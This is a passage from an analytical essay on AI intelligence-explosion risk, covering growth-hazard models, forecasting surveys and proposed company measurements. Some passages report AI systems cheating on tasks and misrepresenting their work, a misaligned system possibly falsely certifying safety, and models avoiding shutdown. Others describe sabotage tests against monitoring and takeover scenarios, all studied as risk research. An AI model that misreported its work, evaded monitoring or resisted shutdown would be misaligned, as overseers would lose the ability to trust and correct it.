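Economists have approached the question from another direction, by asking whether faster growth is good or bad for long-term survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled an economy in which each level of technology brings some yearly chance of catastrophe, called the hazard rate. If that rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A, the total hazard that people face on the way to a safer level is

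∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The term dA/dt is the speed of progress. Twice the speed means half the time at each level, and so half the total hazard.

If a dangerous period lasts 20 years with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 18 per cent. Getting through it in ten years reduces this to just under 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner and Trammell add a second reason for optimism: richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should give up more consumption for safety. Under good policy, the hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period closer.

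The result depends on where the danger comes from. If introducing each of 20 new technologies carries a 1 per cent risk, instead of each year carrying that risk, the total is still 18 per cent, but faster progress no longer reduces it. If haste doubles the risk of each introduction, the total rises to 33 per cent. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can increase total risk if it adds enough danger directly or if policy fails badly enough.

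AI seems to involve both kinds of danger. The risk that a terrorist will use an existing model to make a pathogen accumulates year by year, so it helps to reach better defences sooner. Each newly trained system also brings a risk that it will be uncontrollable, and hurrying probably makes that risk worse. Nobody has measured either risk at any level of AI capability. Chan and colleagues expect institutions to respond too slowly, which is also hard to reconcile with the assumption about good policy.

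Charles Jones, whose equation underlies the estimates of r, considered a different problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Let AI raise consumption by 10 per cent a year but carry a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year that people use it. How long should they continue before they stop and keep the gains? In his model, people should continue until

value of a year of life / annual consumption = growth rate / extinction rate

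The right-hand side is 10. Jones put the left-hand side at about 6 for the United States today. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, because an additional year of life becomes worth more relative to additional consumption.

How long people should use AI depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as they grow richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, they should use AI for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is about one in three. If the benefit falls faster, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, they should stop after about four and a half years. Consumption then rises by 57 per cent, and the risk of extinction is 4 per cent. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI helps them live much longer, because they are then weighing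 lives against lives.

Jones's model shows how much risk might be worth taking, but not how much risk there is. The 1 per cent annual risk of extinction is an illustrative assumption, and it stays the same however fast growth becomes. If faster growth also made extinction more likely, the right-hand side might not increase. For example, growth of 20 per cent with an extinction risk of 2 per cent a year gives the same ratio as before, so people would stop at the same level of consumption after half as many years, with the same total risk.

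### Can safety research keep up?

None of these models includes automated safety research, though it is probably the best reason to think that an intelligence explosion might not make AI more dangerous. If AI can do the work of millions of researchers, some of that work could be on alignment. A decade of safety research might then fit into a year, just as a decade of capability research would.

AI agents have already done some safety research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one as a case where AI has beaten human experts. The experiment is evidence that agents can make progress on an alignment problem, but people chose the problem and how to score the answers.

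Much safety research has no such score. A developer can measure whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate, but it is much harder to measure whether a model would behave well once it could deceive its testers. Designing AI tests is also central to safety work, and METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the development of new capabilities relative to technical safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening.

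Mistakes in capabilities research and safety research also have different consequences. Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. If a system doing AI research falsely claims to have made training more efficient, the next training run will probably expose the error, but if it falsely claims to have made a model safe, the developer may release the model. A misaligned system may have a reason to make a false claim about safety.

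A simple calculation shows how far safety could fall behind. Suppose that AI makes capability research ten times faster. It also speeds up four fifths of safety research by the same factor, but the rest takes as long as before, perhaps because people have to decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. Safety research as a whole is then

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times faster. This is a remarkable improvement, but developers would have done only about a third as much safety research by the time they reached each new level of capability.

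Companies could make up the difference by delaying capability gains. A company with a three-month lead could spend it entirely on safety and do research that would have taken nearly 11 months at the old pace before its rival caught up. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how fast capabilities increase, and support safety research with computing power, tax incentives and prizes. Without such measures, the competition that Armstrong and colleagues modelled would push companies to use their automated researchers mainly on capabilities.

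Automated safety research could considerably reduce the danger of an intelligence explosion, and it makes the most pessimistic arguments less convincing. But the evidence so far covers problems with clear scores, and this counterargument works only if AI can be trusted with problems that lack clear scores before it becomes dangerous.

### The effect of making an explosion less likely

If p is the chance of an intelligence explosion, the total risk of catastrophe is

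p × (risk with an explosion) + (1 − p) × (risk without one)

In an illustrative case, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent with an intelligence explosion and 10 per cent without one. If an explosion has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the total risk is 15 per cent. Cutting that chance to 20 per cent, which would be a very large change, lowers the total risk to 12 per cent.

The reduction is fairly small because most of the remaining risk doesn't depend on an explosion. The size of the reduction depends on the difference between the two conditional risks, as the table shows.

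| Risk with an explosion | Risk without one | Total if an explosion has a 50% chance | Total if it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | 11% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | 16% |

Two people can therefore agree on every estimate of r and still disagree about whether slowing AI research is worthwhile. With the original numbers, making an explosion safer would help more than making it less likely. Halving the risk of catastrophe if an explosion happens, from 20 to 10 per cent, would lower the total risk to 10 per cent, even if the chance of an explosion stayed at 50 per cent.

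The calculation assumes that the explosion causes the extra risk. Part of the difference in risk might instead come from the kind of company that would allow an explosion. A reckless company may be more likely both to automate all its research and to release an unsafe model, and it would still be reckless if something prevented the explosion. The risk also depends on how the explosion is prevented, since a law that slowed only the most careful developer could leave less careful ones to determine how fast AI advances.

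The risk without an explosion also depends on how long the dangerous period would last. If preventing an explosion meant spending another 30 years with dangerous systems, at a risk of 1 per cent a year, the risk without an explosion would be 26 per cent instead of 10. Cutting the chance of an explosion from 50 to 20 per cent would then raise the total risk from 23 per cent to about 25.

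## Testing the assumptions against forecasts and measurements

People who disagree strongly about the risk from AI often expect similar progress, so better measurements of progress might do little to narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) examined this by asking both sides what evidence would change their minds.

### What would change people's minds

In a forecasting tournament that FRI ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, mostly on geopolitical questions with answers due within two years.

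Critics suggested that the groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments for long enough. FRI therefore recruited 22 people for an eight-week project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent. The other eleven were safety researchers and generalists worried about AI. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views.

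At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

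The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. They and the FRI staff came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned 33 of these into questions. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each one, then about an hour on each of the four most promising. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

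One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap within a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

This is an average over both possible answers, and the rules of probability limit how large it can be:

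P(catastrophe if the event happens) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(event)

If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 per cent and considers an event 20 per cent likely, seeing it happen can raise their estimate to 0.6 per cent at most. Only an event they considered about 1 per cent likely could raise it to 10 per cent. A low expected change therefore doesn't show that the sceptics were stubborn, because they might be quite willing to change their minds but almost certain that they won't see evidence that would lead them to.

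Questions about AI progress, including near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities, turned out to be weak cruxes. The concerned participants cared most about the results of alignment research, while the sceptics looked for lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

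The project is good evidence that near-term progress explains little of this disagreement, though the group was small and FRI chose its members because they disagreed. The definition of catastrophe was also narrow, requiring extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion. A permanent dictatorship over eight billion people would not count, nor would a world in which people lived comfortably but had lost all influence to AI. The results therefore provide little evidence about the arguments on coups and gradual disempowerment.

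The estimates also depended on the time frame. When FRI asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey, run with FRI, in which 8 people with experience in AI research or forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, grew as much in any two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

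The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. METR then asked what their estimates would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent and the experts' to 20.5 per cent, so this result would remove most of the gap. Better-than-human scores on research tasks lasting about a day would have changed both groups' estimates little, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

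METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is still below this threshold. If effective compute grew at twice its old pace for a year, it would have to grow at four times the old pace the next year to average three times over the two years. The comparison is loose because METR's estimate covers one company and uses a different baseline.

The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster as bad as Covid and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median estimates were all below 0.5 per cent, while the experts' were all above 18 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained.

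This was partly because participants interpreted the assumption differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. With so few participants, the medians could easily have been different, and METR calls the results only suggestive. But like the earlier project, the survey found that people who shared a view of progress still disagreed about danger.

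### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people, whom they found through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven of the participants worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. One author identified the main themes, and Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories for the charts.

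Twenty of the 25 people named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen also doubted that growth would be explosive, because of technical limits such as a shortage of compute. At least 11 people therefore did both, so someone can worry about automated research without expecting explosive growth. The most common concerns were that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI and that institutions would fall behind. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

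Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some participants thought experience explained the difference, since company staff had watched earlier objections fail. Others pointed out that people who already expect automated research are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. The academics had incentives too, and one said that a researcher who raised the subject risked looking like a crackpot.

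Most of the people invited did not take part, so the counts can't show how common these views are in the field. They also depend on how the answers are sorted. According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for themselves or governments, but the detailed breakdown puts the figure at half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

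The interviews are more useful as a record of what people said would change their minds. Eight interviewees mentioned coding ability, often citing METR's time horizon, and five mentioned demonstrations such as discovering a new algorithm. One guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away. By April 2026, METR had measured a 16-hour horizon, which is only 1.3 doublings short of 40 hours. Interviewing the same people again would show whether such milestones changed their views.

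### How earlier forecasts turned out

In FRI's 2022 tournament, the experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Field and colleagues note that an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. This was five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected.

The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for that year, it found that progress on the measurable ones had been very roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted. *AI 2027* has AI surpassing human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, AI would reach that point after about 35 months, in March 2028.

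That grade is a poor guide to later years if the pace changes, and by November 2026 the group expected even the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Its forecasts had also changed for reasons unrelated to new data. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to the model made the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, a larger change than new evidence caused. The group has since largely reversed this move to later dates. According to the AI Futures Project, changing two disputed parameters within the same model moved the date from June 2028 to December 2029.

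Forecasters also have to decide how much a single surprise should change their forecasts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher explains that two new models had performed well above his expectations. He thought this alone should change his forecast only a little, since some models are bound to be large improvements. When the next model also performed well above his expectations, he took it as much stronger evidence that they were wrong.

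The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts from 2026. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Under FRI's demanding definition, AGI must outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

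The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon is easier to check. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public said 2037. The 80 per cent horizon was probably about 3.2 hours in April 2026, which is 1.3 doublings short of eight hours. Even at seven months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts could still be right if progress slows soon, but their median looks too late, as it did in 2022. The superforecasters, who expected slower progress than the experts in 2022, now expect faster progress.

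### What a correct forecast shows about danger

Someone who correctly predicts benchmark scores deserves more trust about future scores. Their success gives less reason to trust their views about risk if people with other views would have made the same predictions.

Suppose a person gives equal weight to three views:

| View | Speed of progress | Risk of catastrophe | Weight before | Weight after |
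|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow | 1% | 33% | 20% |
| B | Fast | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| C | Fast | 20% | 33% | 40% |

The person's overall estimate of the risk starts at 7.3 per cent. A benchmark result that was twice as likely if progress is fast then changes the weights as shown, raising the estimate to 8.6 per cent. More results of this kind could eventually rule out slow progress, but they would never raise the estimate above 10.5 per cent, because views B and C predict the same benchmark scores. To decide between those views, the person needs evidence about the goals of AI systems or about how institutions respond.

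A forecast of a specific dangerous ability is more informative. If someone correctly predicts when AI will be able to find and exploit flaws in hospital software, defenders learn which systems to protect and by when. The prediction removes one of the main uncertainties in the misuse argument, though it doesn't establish that anyone will carry out such an attack or that the attack would do lasting harm.

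Forecasting surveys can test predictions about AI's consequences as well as its capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. The rest covered real-world effects, including cyberattacks, loss of control and company revenue. Scoring the two halves separately can show whether people who accurately predict technical progress also accurately predict harm. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, so the comparison has to rely on smaller incidents.

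### Measurements that companies could publish

AI companies hold most of the data that would test these assumptions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measurements, which fall roughly into four groups:

| What people want to know | Proposed measurements | Who could provide them |
|---|---|---|
| How good is AI at AI research? | Scores on research tasks; trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; yearly savings in compute | Companies and outside evaluators |
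| How much of the research does AI do? | Staff surveys; records of how researchers spend their time; number of researchers; division of compute between activities; compute's share of R&D spending | Companies; outsiders can estimate staff numbers and compute use |
| Which decisions does AI influence or make? | Surveys about high-stakes decisions; lists of what AI may do without human approval | Companies |
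| Would people notice if something went wrong? | Tests for misaligned behaviour; staged attempts at sabotage; defects in AI-generated work; real incidents of subversion | Companies, with some help from outside evaluators |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. This would directly test the hope that automated safety research can keep up with capabilities. It is one of the easier comparisons to make, because companies already run tests of research ability and could give safety and other teams the same survey questions.

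Several of the measurements are ambiguous on their own. If compute's share of spending rises, AI may be replacing researchers, or the company may have bought more chips for training. A falling defect rate can also mislead. Suppose AI makes 1,000 changes to a company's code each month and 2 per cent are faulty, which is 20 faulty changes. If it later makes 10,000 changes a month and 1 per cent are faulty, there are 100. Whether this is worse depends on how many of the faults reviewers catch and how serious they are.

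The staged sabotage tests are the most direct measure of oversight. An evaluator tells an AI system to disrupt research in a copy of the company's working environment and counts how often the company's monitoring catches it. The result shows whether a saboteur would succeed but not whether the company's models would attempt sabotage without being told to.

Some figures would reveal commercial secrets or private information about staff, and companies have an incentive to publish only flattering figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on attempts at subversion, the use of AI in important decisions, how companies divide their compute, and compute's share of spending. Governments could then publish industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's secrets but could hide the fact that one company had moved far ahead of the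 others.

Publishing a measurement also doesn't settle how to respond to it. Anthropic has reported how much AI contributes to its research and how well people can oversee it, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the company has not proposed levels at which these measurements would trigger limits. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were divided on whether such limits would work. One said that the more precisely a rule defines its threshold, the further it gets from the risk it is meant to prevent. Almost all of them favoured more transparency.

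### Separating labour from compute

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data that would fill the gaps in their model. They want to know how quickly algorithms improve inside companies, how companies divide their R&D budgets among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want the training compute of recent models, because public estimates have been poor since 2024.

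Spending data alone can't show whether a large automated workforce would run short of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Since this would be expensive, companies could vary AI labour instead of human labour. They could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

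Asking about a doubling would do little to show whether compute is a bottleneck, because the answers would be similar either way. The table uses the formula for research effort from the discussion of bottlenecks, with equal weight on labour and compute, to show how much research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed. A low elasticity of substitution means that labour can't make up for a lack of chips.

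| Elasticity of substitution | 2 times the labour | 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 1.46-fold | 4.3-fold |

A manager couldn't reliably tell a gain of 33 per cent from one of 46 per cent. With ten times the labour, the gains are 80 and 330 per cent, which a trial might distinguish. A company could run that trial by increasing its number of agents tenfold, which it couldn't do with employees.

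A convincing trial would need four groups of teams. The first would work as usual, the second would get ten times as many agents, the third ten times the compute for experiments, and the fourth both. If extra agents helped only the teams that also had extra compute, chips would be the bottleneck. If extra agents helped neither group that received them, the agents might be poor at research, and the trial would provide little evidence about what better agents could do. The company would also have to keep the chips that run the agents separate from those used for experiments.

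Such a trial would last weeks or months, so it might miss a shortage that appears only after researchers have used up the ideas that take few resources to test. The results would also apply to only one generation of models, but repeating the trial with each new generation would show whether the bottleneck was getting worse.

### Observations that would change the arguments

The table lists observations that companies, evaluators or governments could make in the next few years. Most would strengthen or weaken some of the five risk arguments and barely affect the others. The opposite observation would usually have the opposite effect on the same arguments.

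| Possible observation | Assumption it tests | Effect on the risk arguments |
|---|---|---|
| In a randomised trial, a model 4.5 ECI points better doubles research effort | AI progress can sustain its own acceleration | Strengthens sudden takeover and coups through exclusive access |
| Ten times as many agents achieve little without more chips | Software alone can drive an explosion | Weakens sudden takeover; little effect on gradual loss of influence |
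| AI matches people on open-ended research projects lasting a month | AI can take over the hard parts of research | Strengthens arguments that depend on speed, especially for forecasters who now doubt an acceleration |
| The time between model generations keeps shrinking | Generation time has no floor near today's level | Strengthens sudden takeover; leaves less time to respond to misuse |
| AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research | Safety research falls behind | Weakens sudden takeover and Carlsmith's argument |
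| Monitoring catches a falling share of staged sabotage | People can oversee automated research | Strengthens sudden takeover and Carlsmith's argument, and makes secret loyalties harder to detect |
| Evaluators find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | AI has the abilities it would need to escape control | Strengthens sudden takeover and Carlsmith's argument |
| Open models fall further behind the best closed ones | Capabilities spread quickly | Strengthens coups through exclusive access; weakens misuse by outsiders |
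| AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work before vaccine production gets faster | Defences keep pace with attacks | Strengthens misuse |
| AI improves as fast at messy jobs as at programming, and labour's share of income falls | AI can replace people across most of society | Strengthens gradual loss of influence |
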